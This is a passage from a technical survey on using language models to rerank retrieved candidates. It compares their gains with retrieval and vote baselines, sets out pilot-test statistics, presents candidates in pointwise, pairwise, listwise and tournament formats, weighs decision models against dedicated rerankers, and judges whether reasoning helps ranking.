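Thirty products make 435 pairs, of which the model reversed about 26 per user on Beauty when it had only titles, and about 12 when it also had the scores. Wang concludes that the scores helped mainly because the model changed the order less. The drop in reversals is reliable because all 500 users contribute to it, but the improvement in nDCG is not. In Wang's main comparison, the same model reached an nDCG of .0045 on Beauty without the scores, so two runs without scores differ by more than the scores appeared to add.

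Wang also tried a weighted blend of the two orders, choosing the weight on the test users, which favours the blend. Even so, the blend only matched the filtering order on Beauty, and its 8% higher score on Movies was not significant.

An earlier version of the paper reported gains, but they came from small rerankers trained on purchase data, not from language models. On three further Amazon datasets, these rerankers beat collaborative filtering with p below .0001. Wang then found that some test users were also in the training data, so the rerankers had already been trained on the products they were supposed to predict. On Toys, one reranker scored .080 for users in its training data and .0064 for the others. When the training and test users were separate, none of the three trained rerankers significantly beat collaborative filtering on any of six datasets.

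Wang limits the conclusion to systems like those in the tests. Recall was low, the text was mostly titles, and the rerankers lacked signals a commercial system would have, such as how long a user looked at a product. The tests could also have missed a small improvement because few users had a right answer among the candidates.

### A vote among retrieved examples

A simple baseline can sometimes achieve most of a language model's performance. Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, studied the labelling of political texts. For each new text, their system retrieves the 8 to 20 most similar human-labelled texts and puts them in the prompt with definitions of the labels. The baseline, which uses no language model, returns the most common label among the same examples and breaks ties by similarity.

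The scores below are F1 on the test sets, weighted by how common each label is. The first column is Mistral-7B with definitions but no examples:

| Texts | Labels | No examples | Vote | Mistral-7B | Llama-3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Party manifestos | 49 | .404 | .515 | .551 | .570 |
| US protests | 5 | .658 | .649 | .677 | .639 |
| Violence in Pakistan | 12 | .548 | .760 | .774 | .806 |

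The vote alone accounted for 75% of Mistral-7B's gain from the examples on manifestos and 93% on violence reports. The models beat the vote in five of the six comparisons, by .015 to .056. Comparing the model only with its own score without examples would have made improvements that came mostly from retrieval look like the model's own.

Mishra and colleagues then divided the development data by how far the retrieved labels agreed. When all the labels were the same, the vote matched or beat both models. On manifestos it was right for 93.8% of such texts, against 83.1% for Mistral-7B and 89.2% for Llama-3.3-70B. The models did better in the quarter of texts where the two leading labels had the most similar support. They were right for 47.6% and 49.2% of manifesto sentences there, against 28.9% for the vote. The other two datasets had smaller differences in the same direction. Mishra and colleagues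 did not test these subsets for significance. Both models are also old, so a current model might well overrule a unanimous vote less often.

A system could therefore accept the neighbours' label when they agree and call the model only when they disagree. Rare labels need a separate check, because a vote favours common ones. With every label weighted equally, Llama-3.3-70B's lead over the vote on the violence reports grows from .046 to .088.

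### Readable text and hidden evidence

One explanation for these results is that a model helps when the text it is given contains the information needed to choose, and hurts when the first-stage order is based on information missing from that text. A match report contains enough information to tell a football team from a country. Collaborative filtering, however, ranks products by what thousands of other customers bought, and product titles contain little of that information.

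Several of Wang's results fit this. The Electronics products had codes instead of titles, so GPT-4o-mini had no descriptive text to use and returned them in their original order. On news, where headlines are informative about the article, four models scored 17% to 31% above collaborative filtering, though with p-values above .40. The Amazon Video Games test by Dong and colleagues also fits. The language model beat collaborative filtering only when the wrong candidates were popular games, which made popularity less useful for finding the right one.

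The Earth-observation study is evidence against the second half of the explanation. Its first-stage order came partly from a network trained on which datasets scientists cite. The language models could not see those citations, but four of the five still improved the order. A model can therefore improve an order that is partly based on evidence it cannot see, if the text holds useful evidence that the retriever has not fully used. Yu and colleagues suggest that citation training favours popular datasets and that a model reading the descriptions can partly correct this, but they did not test this explanation.

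A language model can make the order worse even when the relevant evidence is in its prompt. Mistral-7B was given the retrieved labels and still did worse than a unanimous vote. GPT-5.4-mini sometimes chose the country for "England" even though the text showed that England was playing football. A model that changes an order will sometimes replace a right answer with a wrong one, and the more often the first candidate is already right, the more chances it has to do so. This would explain the small losses in entity disambiguation where the encoder scored above 90. Room for improvement doesn't guarantee a gain, however. Collaborative filtering left plenty of room on Beauty, and the models still failed to improve on it.

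A language model is most promising when the first candidate is often wrong and the prompt contains enough information to identify the right one. A builder can check both conditions on about 50 queries whose right answer is in the list. They can count how often that answer is already first without running a model. For the remaining queries, someone who knows the subject can read exactly what the model would see, with the candidates shuffled, and try to pick the right answer. If that person can't, the prompt probably lacks the evidence, and more text per candidate may help more than a larger model.

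### Running a pilot test

The most important baseline is the first-stage order as the live system would return it, after reasonable tuning, because a weak retriever makes any reranker look good. If labelled examples are available, the test should also include the neighbour vote and a small dedicated reranker, which usually costs much less to run than the language model. Blending the model's score with the first-stage score is also worth trying. In Wang and Luo's anonymous-review study, blending helped the weaker models but not the strongest. The builder should choose the prompt and blend weight on one set of queries and measure the result on another that shares no users or documents with the first.

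Every method should get the same queries and candidate lists, so that the comparison is paired. Suppose that on 500 queries, the first-stage order and the model are both right on 380 and both wrong on 60, while only the model is right on 40 and only the first-stage order is right on 20. The model raises accuracy from 80% to 84%, and only the 60 queries where exactly one method is right help show which is better. If the two methods were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 40 to 20 would occur in about one test in a hundred. The 95% confidence interval for the gain is about 1 to 7 percentage points.

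For scores such as MRR, Yu and colleagues used a paired bootstrap. They computed the difference between the two methods for each query, drew a new sample of the queries with replacement, and averaged the differences in that sample. They repeated the sampling and averaging 10,000 times and took the middle 95% of the averages as the confidence interval. A small pilot can mislead. In their results, GPT-5.5 raised MRR by .081 on 200 queries but by only .038 on 600.

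A large pilot can still be uninformative if most queries tie. Queries whose right answer isn't in the list always tie, whatever the model, because both methods score zero. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 2-to-1 split like the one above, a test needs about 70 untied queries. If 12% of queries are untied, that takes roughly 600 queries. On Wang's Beauty data, at most 3.2% of users could be untied, so the test would need at least 2,200 users, but the whole dataset has only 938.

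The model and the existing order always tie on queries whose right answer was not retrieved, so the builder can save money by running the model only on the other queries. Multiplying the gain on those queries by recall gives the gain over all queries. A 5-point gain becomes 4 points overall at 80% recall, but only 0.4 at 8%.

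## Choosing how to put the candidates to the model

If a pilot shows that a model improves on the first-stage order, the next decision is how to present the candidates to it. A program can send 100 candidates in one request or spread them over thousands of requests. The choice usually affects cost much more than quality.

For a short list, the simplest format is usually enough. The entity-disambiguation prompt with 16 candidates, for example, takes one call per name. Other formats help when the list is long or when the system must rank or score the candidates.

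### One, two or a few candidates per call

In the pointwise format, the prompt contains the query, one candidate and a question such as "Does this passage answer the query?" The model doesn't have to write a reply. To choose its next token, a language model computes a score, or logit, for every token it knows, and the program can read the logits of "yes" and "no". The candidate's score is then

p = e^yes / (e^yes + e^no)

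With logits of 2.0 for "yes" and 0.5 for "no", p is 0.82. The program computes p for every candidate and sorts them by it. A list of 100 takes 100 calls, which can run at the same time. The order of the list can't affect the scores, and the program can drop every candidate below a chosen cut-off.

The weakness of pointwise scoring is that the model never compares two candidates. In the football report, "England" and "England national football team" might both score 0.9, so small errors would decide which comes first. *ListK* (2026) describes pointwise scores as often unreliable when the model hasn't been trained for the task. Some APIs also don't return logits. A program can ask for a rating from 0 to 10 instead, but ratings often tie. *Cross-Pollination Retrieval* (2026) rated ten finalists per query this way, and several shared the top rating for 362 of 1,300 queries.

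A pairwise prompt contains the query and two candidates, and the model names the more relevant one. The program combines the results into a score for each candidate, for example by counting wins. 100 candidates form 4,950 pairs (100 × 99 / 2). Because a model may favour whichever candidate comes first, the program can compare each pair in both orders, which takes 9,900 calls.

Comparing every pair of candidates can be more accurate, according to *Leveraging Reference Documents for Zero-Shot Ranking via Large Language Models* (2025), but the number of comparisons grows with the square of the list's length. The results can also contradict each other, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. A system that needs only the best candidate can run a knockout. Each comparison eliminates one candidate, so a list of 100 takes 99 comparisons, but a single wrong comparison can eliminate the right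 answer.

The setwise format extends the knockout to small groups. In each call, the model picks the best of c candidates, which eliminates the other c − 1. Finding the best of 100 takes 33 calls with groups of four and 11 with groups of ten. To find the whole top ten, a program can use heapsort, which arranges the candidates in a tree with each group's winner above the others. After removing the overall winner, the program repeats only the comparisons along one branch. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2025) instead uses an insertion sort, which starts from the first-stage order and needs fewer calls when that order is good. A plain setwise reply gives only the winner and leaves the other candidates in the group unordered.

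### Ranking a list in windows

In the listwise format, which RankGPT uses, the model writes out the order of the whole list. Ranking 20 candidates orders 190 pairs in one call. For longer lists, *Is ChatGPT Good at Search?* introduced a sliding window that starts at the bottom of the list. With 100 candidates, a window of 20 and a stride of 10, the first call ranks positions 81 to 100. The second ranks positions 71 to 90, which now include the ten best from the first call. The last call ranks positions 1 to 20.

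This takes (100 − 20)/10 + 1, or 9, calls. *RankLLM* (Sharifymoghaddam, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), a paper on a software package for reranking, gives a formula that yields 8 because it leaves out the first window. The calls must run one after another because each window depends on the result of the previous one.

If the model makes no mistakes, the ten best candidates end up in the top ten, but the eleventh best may stay near the bottom. If the eleven best all start in the last 20 places, the first call puts the eleventh in position 91, which no later window includes. An excellent candidate that the model wrongly ranks eleventh in a window gets stuck in the same way. A system that needs 20 good passages should therefore use a smaller stride or make a second pass.

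A cheaper model can do part of the ranking. In tests of the sliding window on the BEIR datasets, GPT-3.5 ranked the first 100 candidates and GPT-4 reranked only the best 30 of those. This cost a fifth as much as using GPT-4 throughout.

*FIRST* (2024) avoids the slow step of writing out the order. It labels the candidates with letters, reads the logits of all the letters at the point where the model would write the first one, and ranks the candidates by logit, highest first. Ordinary training mainly teaches a model to get the first letter right, so the developers added a training objective that rewards the correct order of the logits. A list of 100 candidates still takes nine windows, but the model computes only one output token per window.

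The method needs access to the model's logits and works best when the model has special training. *An Early FIRST Reproduction and Improvements to Single-Token Decoding* (Chen, Pradeep and Lin, 2024) confirmed that the method was faster and maintained its quality on data from other fields. *SPD* (2026) is a newer alternative in which a trained component reads the whole ranking from the model's internal state in one pass and places each candidate exactly once.

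### Tournaments

A tournament also splits the list into batches, but several candidates advance from each one. With 100 candidates, the model picks four from each of five batches of 20, then picks the final four from a sixth batch made up of those 20. The first five batches can run at the same time, so the whole process takes two rounds, compared with nine for the sliding window.

If the model makes no mistakes, the best four candidates always survive, so a selector loses nothing. But if a batch contains five relevant candidates, the fifth is dropped even when the other batches contain none. If the program spreads eight relevant candidates over the five batches at random, some batch gets five or more about 4% of the time. If all eight are in the retriever's first 20 and the batches follow the retriever's order, four are certain to be dropped. *TourRank* (2024) therefore spreads candidates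 from each part of the retriever's ranking evenly over the groups. It also shuffles each group and runs several tournaments.

Running more tournaments doesn't always help. On four search tasks, *OBLIQ-IR* (2026) compared running one TourRank tournament of 13 calls with running five tournaments. With five, nDCG@10 rose from .228 to .281 on congressional hearings but fell from .089 to .080 on finding texts by the same author. Scores on the other two tasks changed by less than .01.

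*Cross-Pollination Retrieval* used a current model to run a tournament among 151 candidates. The model picked five candidates from each of eight groups of 18 or 19, then five from each of two groups of 20. It rated the ten finalists separately and broke any ties with one more call. On average, each query took 20.2 calls and cost 7.1 cents. Tournaments also suit very large lists. In *OBLIQ-Bench*, Tchuindjo, Shah and Khattab (2026) ran one with GPT-5.2, and its recall@10 stayed far above that of a leading embedding model as the pool of difficult wrong candidates grew.

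### Calls, tokens and quality

The number of calls affects speed and request limits, but most of the cost depends on how much text the model reads. For 100 candidates, the counts are:

| Format | Calls | Candidate texts read |
|---|---|---|
| Whole list in one request | 1 | 100 |
| Tournament, 4 promoted from each batch of 20 | 6 | 120 |
| Windows of 20, stride 10 | 9 | 180 |
| Pointwise | 100 | 100 |
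| Every pair, one order | 4,950 | 9,900 |
| Every pair, both orders | 9,900 | 19,800 |

Wang, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Realm*, compared several methods using the same models. These are their results for Flan-T5-XL, an old model with 3 billion parameters, reranking 100 candidates from TREC Deep Learning 2019:

| Method | nDCG@10 | Calls | Prompt tokens | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten tournaments (TourRank) | .643 | 130 | 95,257 | 96.8 |
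| Selected pairs (PRP-Graph) | .676 | 493 | 212,885 | 43.0 |
| Setwise, heapsort | .692 | 130 | 41,666 | 10.1 |
| Setwise, insertion | .690 | 106 | 34,733 | 5.3 |
| Realm | .705 | 80 | 25,823 | 4.0 |

Realm, the paper's own method, compares candidates in small groups that all include one shared candidate, the pivot. It uses the differences between the logits to estimate how relevant each candidate is and how certain that estimate is, then drops most candidates that rank below the pivot and repeats. The setwise methods did nearly as well as Realm, and both beat selected pairs with less than a fifth of the tokens. The tournament result is weak evidence about current models, because small models handle long prompts badly.

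In the *RankLLM* tests, trained rerankers in different formats also scored close together. Their average nDCG@10 over five years of TREC Deep Learning was .604 for a pointwise model, .618 for a pairwise one, .621 for a listwise one and .609 for a single-token one. These are different models, so the scores don't isolate the effect of the format. Among general models, only the small ones were poor at listwise ranking. Two with 7 and 8 billion parameters averaged .556 and .563, while GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash both reached .611. These results only partly support *ListK*, which calls general models poor at listwise ranking.

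### Decision models against dedicated rerankers

Decision models return probabilities directly, so they can be used for two of these formats without access to logits. Gruber tested both. One format scores each passage in a separate request, using the probability of "yes" to the question of whether it is relevant to the query. The other puts the query and every candidate in a single request and scores each candidate by the probability that it is the most relevant. This amounts to one setwise call over the whole list.

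The 19 decision models came from 12 vendors, and three ran in both formats, which makes 22 set-ups. The nine dedicated rerankers, models trained specifically to judge relevance, were five commercial products from Cohere and Voyage AI and four open models. All 31 systems reordered the same candidates, up to 100 per query, for 3,315 different queries. The 35 test sets form six families, each of which counts equally in the mean. These are 13 of the 31 results:

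| System | Questions | Mean nDCG@10 | Cost per 1,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voyage Rerank 3 | dedicated | .540 | $2.84 |
| Cohere Rerank 4 Pro | dedicated | .540 | $5.05 |
| Perplexity Decider v1.2 | one per passage | .540 | $1.27 |
| Perplexity Decider v1.3 | one per query | .538 | $0.99 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Rerank 8B | dedicated | .536 | $2.80 |
| Microsoft Decision 1 | one per passage | .535 | $2.45 |
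| Drex Max v1.1 | one per passage | .534 | $1.91 |
| Perplexity Decider v1.2 | one per query | .534 | $0.99 |
| Perplexity Decider v1.3 | one per passage | .532 | $1.25 |
| Qwen3 Reranker 8B | dedicated | .522 | $12.48 |
| Perplexity Decider Flash v1.3 | one per query | .502 | $0.50 |
| GPT-6 Luna | one per query | .497 | $4.66 |
| Drex Max v1.1 | one per query | .455 | $1.50 |
| First-stage order | | .426 | |

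Of the top systems, the Perplexity models are the cheapest. The saving is proportionally largest on short passages, because Cohere charges mainly per search and the decision models charge per token. Per thousand queries on web passages, Cohere Rerank 4 Pro cost $2.50 and Perplexity v1.2 cost $0.20 or $0.41, depending on the format. On full news articles, Cohere cost $11.02 and Perplexity $3.57 or $3.77. Prices also vary between providers, and another host charges a quarter as much per token for Qwen3 Reranker 8B.

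The mean hides some differences between the families:

| Test sets | First stage | Best decision model | Best dedicated reranker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web passages (TREC Deep Learning) | .493 | .766 | .742 |
| Mixed subjects (BEIR) | .438 | .529 | .552 |
| Queries that need reasoning (BRIGHT) | .137 | .263 | .235 |
| Long German documents | .507 | .539 | .524 |
| Chunks of 2,000 tokens | .579 | .629 | .628 |
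| Full news articles | .401 | .597 | .592 |

Decision models lead most clearly on BRIGHT, where 17 of the 22 set-ups beat the best dedicated reranker. Dedicated rerankers lead on BEIR by about .02. The result on web passages comes from only 97 queries, and the winner is Microsoft, whose search engine supplied the queries for the underlying collection.

The German average is misleading because in half of the German sets the program cut each document to its first 1,024 tokens, although the median document has 8,390. With this cut, every system did worse than a good first stage, because the answer could be anywhere in the document. With 8,192 tokens, most systems improved on the first stage, and the best dedicated rerankers scored .602 against .587 for the best decision models. The amount of text included from each candidate can therefore matter more than the choice between good rerankers.

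For the two Perplexity models, the format changed the mean by only .006, in opposite directions, and one question per query was about a fifth cheaper. For Drex Max, the format changed the mean by .079. With one question per query, Drex Max did well on small requests but scored below BM25 on the largest. It also led a public ranking of decision models at the time, so a builder can't rely on such a ranking to choose a reranker.

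Whether a single request for all the candidates is faster than a separate request for each depends on their length. With 100 short passages, a single request to Perplexity v1.2 took a median of 0.6 seconds, while the slowest of 100 separate requests took 1.8 seconds. With 20 long German documents, the single request took 7.1 seconds and the slowest separate one took 1.1. A single request also works best when the candidates stay in first-stage order. Some models scored much lower when Gruber shuffled them.

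Gruber did not test Cohere's newer Rerank 5, so the best dedicated rerankers may now be ahead.

### How much the training contributes

Gruber's systems use different underlying models, so the results can't show whether training a model to make decisions also makes it better at reranking. Dinzinger, Ghosh Dastidar and Granitzer (2026), in *System One Models Are Not Better Rerankers*, tested this with six Qwen models. For each, they compared the untrained version (a general chat model asked a yes/no question), versions trained as decision models and versions trained as rerankers. All of them reordered BM25's top 100 on ten test collections, where BM25 alone averaged .432. These are the best average nDCG@10 scores of each kind:

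| Parameters | No special training | Decision training | Reranker training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | .266 | .273 | .561 |
| 0.8 billion | .339 | .342 | .571 |
| 4 billion | .524 | .499 | .587 |
| 8 billion | .511 | .517 | .594 |
| 9 billion | .531 | .538 | .594 |
| 27 billion | .564 | .601 | .596 |

For models of up to 9 billion parameters, reranker training worked clearly better than decision training, which added almost nothing. Without reranker training, the two smallest models did worse than BM25. At 27 billion parameters, the two kinds of training worked equally well.

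This fits most of Gruber's results. The full-size Perplexity models have 26 billion parameters, so their success may come more from a capable, low-priced base model than from decision training. One of Gruber's results is evidence to the contrary. A decision model with 9.65 billion parameters matched Qwen3 Reranker 8B on average and beat it on BRIGHT, .246 to .204, although the two have different base models.

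Decision models are also meant to give calibrated probabilities, so that about 70% of the passages that score 0.7 are relevant. This would help a program that keeps every passage above a cut-off. Dinzinger and colleagues found that decision models with at least 4 billion parameters were better calibrated than the published rerankers when asked whether a passage answers the query. Slightly rewording the question removed that advantage but hardly changed their ranking. At sizes up to 9 billion parameters, the reranker kept a better set of passages than the decision model at a cut-off of 0.5. A builder should therefore choose the cut-off by testing on labelled queries with the exact wording used in the live system.

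In *Can System-1-Style Decision Models Replace Dedicated Rerankers in RAG?*, Li and Xie (2026) recommend tuning an existing dedicated reranker before trying a replacement. In their tests, tuning offered a better trade-off than switching to a decision model, which sometimes ranked better but could be slower and need far more memory.

### The cost inside a search agent

A search agent may search dozens of times to answer one question, and the reranker runs each time. Sharifymoghaddam and Lin (2026), in *Rerank Before You Reason*, measured the effect of reranking on 830 difficult questions with a fixed document collection. After each search, the agent read either the retriever's first five documents or the top five after a listwise reranker had sorted the first 10, 20 or 50. The same open model, gpt-oss-20b or gpt-oss-120b, served as both agent and reranker.

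They weight tokens by type, because input the system has already processed and stored is cheap and output is expensive. The table applies these weights to their token counts for gpt-oss-120b, counting a stored input token as 0.1 and an output token as 5. The first column shows how much the agent reasoned in text before acting.

| Agent's reasoning | Documents reranked | Correct answers | Weighted tokens per question | Seconds |
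|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | none | 40.4% | 65,000 | 9 |
| Medium | 20 | 54.0% | 205,000 | 16 |
| Medium | 50 | 58.0% | 655,000 | 60 |
| High | none | 51.2% | 1,282,000 | 185 |
| High | 20 | 59.0% | 1,488,000 | 168 |

Reranking 20 documents tripled the medium-reasoning agent's token use but raised its accuracy by nearly 14 points. With reranking, it was also more accurate than the high-reasoning agent without reranking, and used about a sixth of the tokens. The agent made almost as many searches as before, so the gain came mainly from better documents.

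The saving is unusually large here because the high-reasoning runs often reached the model's context limit, after which the system could reuse very little stored input. With gpt-oss-20b, which didn't have this problem, medium reasoning with 20 reranked documents used 263,000 weighted tokens and reached 43.4% accuracy, while high reasoning without reranking used 315,000 and reached 41.4%. Most configurations were run only once, so the two-point difference in accuracy may be due to chance.

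A small dedicated reranker reduces computation further. With gpt-oss-20b, high reasoning and 50 documents, listwise reranking raised accuracy from 41.4% to 56.0%, while a pointwise reranker with 0.6 billion parameters raised it to 52.9%. The smaller reranker achieved 79% of the gain with about 15% of the reranking computation.

### Which format suits which need

| Need | Format to try first | Main risk |
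|---|---|---|
| One answer from a short list | One setwise call with every candidate | The model may favour some positions |
| A score for each candidate, or a cut-off | Pointwise | The right cut-off depends on the model and the wording |
| Candidates from several sources with no common order | Pointwise | Close candidates may tie |
| Many queries at low cost | A dedicated reranker, or a decision model in both formats | Results vary widely between models |
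| The top ten of 100 from a general model | Listwise windows | Good candidates below the tenth place in a window stay behind |
| A few candidates from several hundred | Tournament | A batch may contain more relevant items than it can promote |
| Fast ranking with an open model | Single-token listwise | The model may need special training |
| A close decision between two or three finalists | Pairwise, in both orders | The answers may contradict each other |

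## Deciding whether the model should reason before it answers

Many language models can write out their reasoning before they answer, and a program can often switch this off or limit its length. Researchers disagree about whether reasoning first helps with ranking.

The case for reasoning is strongest when the relevant documents share few words with the query. *Compute Allocation for Reasoning-Intensive Retrieval Agents* (Apparaju and Gupta, 2026) gives the example of a user asking an AI assistant which task to assign to a summer intern. One stored note describes a project that requires security clearance, and another describes exploratory research with a flexible timeline. Neither mentions interns, so the model has to infer that an intern could join the research but probably not the project that needs clearance.

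Having the model reason before it answers adds output tokens, which are slow and expensive to generate. More surprisingly, it can make relevance scores worse.

### The same model with and without reasoning

In *Don't "Overthink" Passage Reranking*, Jedidi, Chuang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5 models of three sizes as pointwise rerankers, which judge one passage at a time. All the models were trained on the same set of about 386,000 query-passage pairs from MS MARCO. A direct version learned to answer "true" or "false" immediately. A reasoning version learned to write an explanation first, using examples that the large reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 had produced for the same pairs. The researchers also tested the reasoning version with its reasoning switched off, by filling in that part of the reply with a statement that the thinking was over.

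Each passage's score was the probability of "true". The table gives nDCG@10 after reranking BM25's top 100, averaged over five years of TREC Deep Learning (web search) and the twelve subjects of BRIGHT, the benchmark of queries that need inference:

| Parameters | Test | Direct | Reasoning | Reasoning switched off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | Web search | .613 | .559 | .567 |
| 1.5 billion | BRIGHT | .190 | .156 | .116 |
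| 3 billion | Web search | .615 | .578 | .583 |
| 3 billion | BRIGHT | .246 | .236 | .234 |
| 7 billion | Web search | .624 | .574 | .588 |
| 7 billion | BRIGHT | .310 | .278 | .308 |

The direct version ranked candidates better than the reasoning version at every size on both tests. At 7 billion parameters, even the model trained to reason ranked better without its reasoning. On BRIGHT, the first-stage order already scored .270. The 7-billion-parameter reasoning model raised that by less than .01, and the smaller models of every kind lowered it. The reasoning version ranked better on a few subjects, including competition mathematics at all three sizes.

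Lu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Reasoning in Document Ranking*, extended the comparison to listwise rerankers, which write out the order of many passages at once. They used newer Qwen3 models and trained the pointwise ones on the same data as Jedidi and colleagues. The listwise ones learned from about 13,000 ranked lists, half of them for imitation and half for reinforcement learning, which rewarded good rankings. These are the nDCG@10 scores after all training:

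| Format | Parameters | BRIGHT, direct | BRIGHT, reasoning | BEIR, direct | BEIR, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pointwise | 4 billion | .255 | .165 | .454 | .401 |
| Pointwise | 8 billion | .268 | .207 | .437 | .393 |
| Listwise | 4 billion | .259 | .250 | .406 | .398 |
| Listwise | 8 billion | .271 | .259 | .418 | .399 |

Reasoning lowered the pointwise models' scores by .04 to .09, but the listwise models' scores by only .01 to .02. The listwise gaps before reinforcement learning were similar, from .003 to .017, and also favoured the direct models. Any one of these small gaps could be noise, but together they are decent evidence that reasoning didn't help these models, though not that it does much harm in a listwise reranker.

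Some reasoning rerankers score well on BRIGHT, but this may be due to their training data. *ReasonRank*, a listwise reasoning model, is one of the strongest. *Query-focused and Memory-aware Reranker for Long Context Processing* (2026) describes a much smaller model that learned from ReasonRank's training set without writing any reasoning. Its average score on BRIGHT was higher than that of the 32-billion-parameter version of ReasonRank.

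All the models in the two controlled studies have at most 8 billion parameters and learned to reason about relevance largely by imitating a larger model. The results are a good reason not to train a small reranker this way, but they are weaker evidence about a large current model that already reasons well.

### How reasoning can spoil a score

Jedidi and colleagues explain the loss with an example. The query is how to help a jammed finger, and the passage mainly compares jammed fingers with broken ones, mentioning a splint in passing. The direct model scored the passage .374. The reasoning model wrote that the passage was "somewhat relevant", that it had to choose between relevant and not relevant, and that the answer was true. Its score was .999. Once the model has written its conclusion, the next word is almost certain, so the probability of "true" no longer measures how relevant the passage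 is. A passage with full instructions would also score about .999, so the ranking could hardly separate the two.

On TREC Deep Learning 2019, the direct 7-billion-parameter model gave 11.4% of passages a score between .1 and .9. The reasoning model gave almost no passages a score in that range, but the share rose to 21.4% when its reasoning was switched off. Without reasoning, that model ranked passages better even though it was usually worse at classifying them as relevant or not, which is the best evidence that the middle scores matter.

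The researchers then tried to restore the middle scores by running the reasoning eight times per passage and averaging the results. This raised nDCG@10 from .574 to .592 on web search and from .278 to .307 on BRIGHT. Averaging also reduces random error, so the improvement doesn't prove that the loss of middle scores was the problem. The average of eight runs still performed worse than a single answer given without reasoning.

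Lu and colleagues found the same extreme scores and a tendency to answer "true" too often. On MS MARCO, their 8-billion-parameter reasoning model accepted 35.9% of relevant passages and 14.5% of irrelevant ones, while the direct model accepted 25.5% and 5.8%. In a list of 100 passages with five relevant ones, the reasoning model would accept about two relevant and 14 irrelevant passages, and the direct model about one relevant and six irrelevant.

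They blame this tendency and poor calibration for the worse rankings, but neither is enough by itself. If every score rose but the order stayed the same, the ranking would not change. The ranking gets worse when the two relevant passages and the 14 irrelevant ones all score close to 1. This explanation is also consistent with the small losses in listwise ranking, where the model compares passages directly and the program never reads a probability.

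A builder can therefore avoid part of the problem by asking the model for a different kind of reply. In their study of anonymous reviews, Wang and Luo first used the probability of "yes" as the score, but it became nearly constant when they turned reasoning on. They then asked for a whole number from 0 to 100, which allows partial matches.

### Results in favour of reasoning

Wang and Luo also conclude that reasoning matters for their task. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, without reasoning, left mean reciprocal rank at .364, the same as the first stage. GPT-6 Luna, with a budget of 2,000 reasoning tokens per comparison, raised it to .445. But these are different models, so the gain could come from the model, the reasoning or both. The choice of model clearly matters in this task, because GPT-6 Astra at low reasoning effort did far better than Luna with its 2,000-token budget.

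Sharifymoghaddam and Lin provide a better comparison, because they changed the reasoning effort and kept the model the same. Before testing their search agents, they had gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b rerank documents for 830 difficult research questions, in the listwise format. The first-stage order had an nDCG@10 of .207, and reranking gave these scores:

| Candidates | 20b, low effort | 20b, medium | 120b, low effort | 120b, medium |
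|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | .253 | .259 | .267 | .268 |
| 20 | .299 | .315 | .323 | .330 |
| 50 | .333 | .367 | .399 | .415 |

More reasoning helped in all six comparisons, most of all for the smaller model with the longest list. It still helped less than using a larger model, since gpt-oss-120b at low effort beat gpt-oss-20b at medium effort every time. The gpt-oss models have no setting without reasoning, so the test can't show whether low effort is better than no reasoning.

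Apparaju and Gupta tested Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning fully off and with it on. When reranking 100 candidates on BRIGHT, the model scored an nDCG@10 of .394 without reasoning and .399 with it. Reasoning raised the cost per query from 4.5 to 5.4 cents and the time from 45 to 63 seconds. The larger Gemini 2.5 Pro reached .412 but cost 17 cents per query. These models are old, but the result suggests that a reasoning mode may not help much even on a benchmark like BRIGHT, which was built to require reasoning.

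Reasoning can also help when the program never asks for a verdict. In the reranker by Yan and colleagues, one model writes reasoning about the question and the candidates. A second model reads all of it, and the program scores each candidate by how much attention it receives from the words of the reasoning. The average nDCG@10 over nine test sets was .822, against .803 for a version that used the words of the question instead. The reasoning version has two trained models and the other only one, which may account for some of the gain, but reasoning also added .014 when neither version had any training. The written reasoning apparently contained useful information that a plain "true" or "false" would have left out.

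### Thinking mode in recommendation

Wang tested two DeepSeek V4 models on the Amazon Movies data with thinking mode on and off. V4-Pro's nDCG@10 was 7% below that of collaborative filtering without thinking and 43% below with it. For V4-Flash, the gap grew from 40% to 50%. Thinking raised the cost for 500 users about 37-fold, from $0.13 to $4.75, which is still only about a cent per user. It also raised the time per user from under a second to between 200 and 500 seconds, which is too slow for a live website.

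Wang suggests that thinking couldn't help because the right film was usually missing from the candidates. This would explain why scores didn't rise, but not why they fell, since users whose film is missing score zero with or without thinking. Only five or six users had the right film among the 30 candidates shown. V4-Pro's score fell by about .0035, which is less than it would fall if the right film dropped from first place to outside the top ten for two users. The test clearly shows the cost of thinking, but it can't show whether thinking makes a model choose worse.

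### Shorter reasoning and reasoning once

If reasoning helps, the model may still need much less of it than it writes by default. *Stop Overthinking* (Liu and Li, 2026) studied Rank-K, a 32-billion-parameter listwise reasoning model. Rank-K's nDCG@10 on TREC Deep Learning 2020 stayed near .642 as its average reply grew from 835 to 5,131 tokens.

To shorten the replies, the researchers generated 16 replies for each of 50,000 training queries. They kept a reply only if it was shorter than the average for its query and ranked the candidates at least as well as average. They trained the model on the shortest remaining reply for each of about 11,000 queries. With BM25's candidates, the average length on five test sets fell from 2,100 to 1,322 tokens, and nDCG@10 fell from .525 to .523. With a better retriever, length fell by 34%, with a similar drop in nDCG@10. Part of the reduction came from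 less repetition, because the original model often settled on an order, raised doubts about it and then returned to it.

Liu and Li did not test Rank-K without reasoning, so we can't tell whether the remaining 1,300 tokens are worthwhile. Their baseline that answers directly, RankZephyr, has only 7 billion parameters. With the better retriever, it matched Rank-K on the 2020 web queries (.804 to .799) but did far worse on translated news articles. Either its small size or its lack of reasoning could explain the worse result.

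Another way to reduce computation is to reason about the query only once. A sliding window over 100 candidates needs nine calls, so a reasoning model explains the same query nine times. *QReason* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found an average similarity of over 90% between ReasonRank's explanations for different windows. It measured similarity with embeddings, which tend to rate any two texts about the same query as similar, so the true overlap may be smaller.

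One system trains a 7-billion-parameter model to write one explanation of what a relevant passage would contain. The explanation is added to the query, and a reranker that does not reason uses the expanded query in every window. On BRIGHT, this raised Qwen2.5-32B's score from .328 to .352 and Qwen3-30B's from .345 to .355. The training was important, because explanations from GPT-4 raised Qwen2.5-32B's score by only .002 and lowered Qwen3-30B's by .026.

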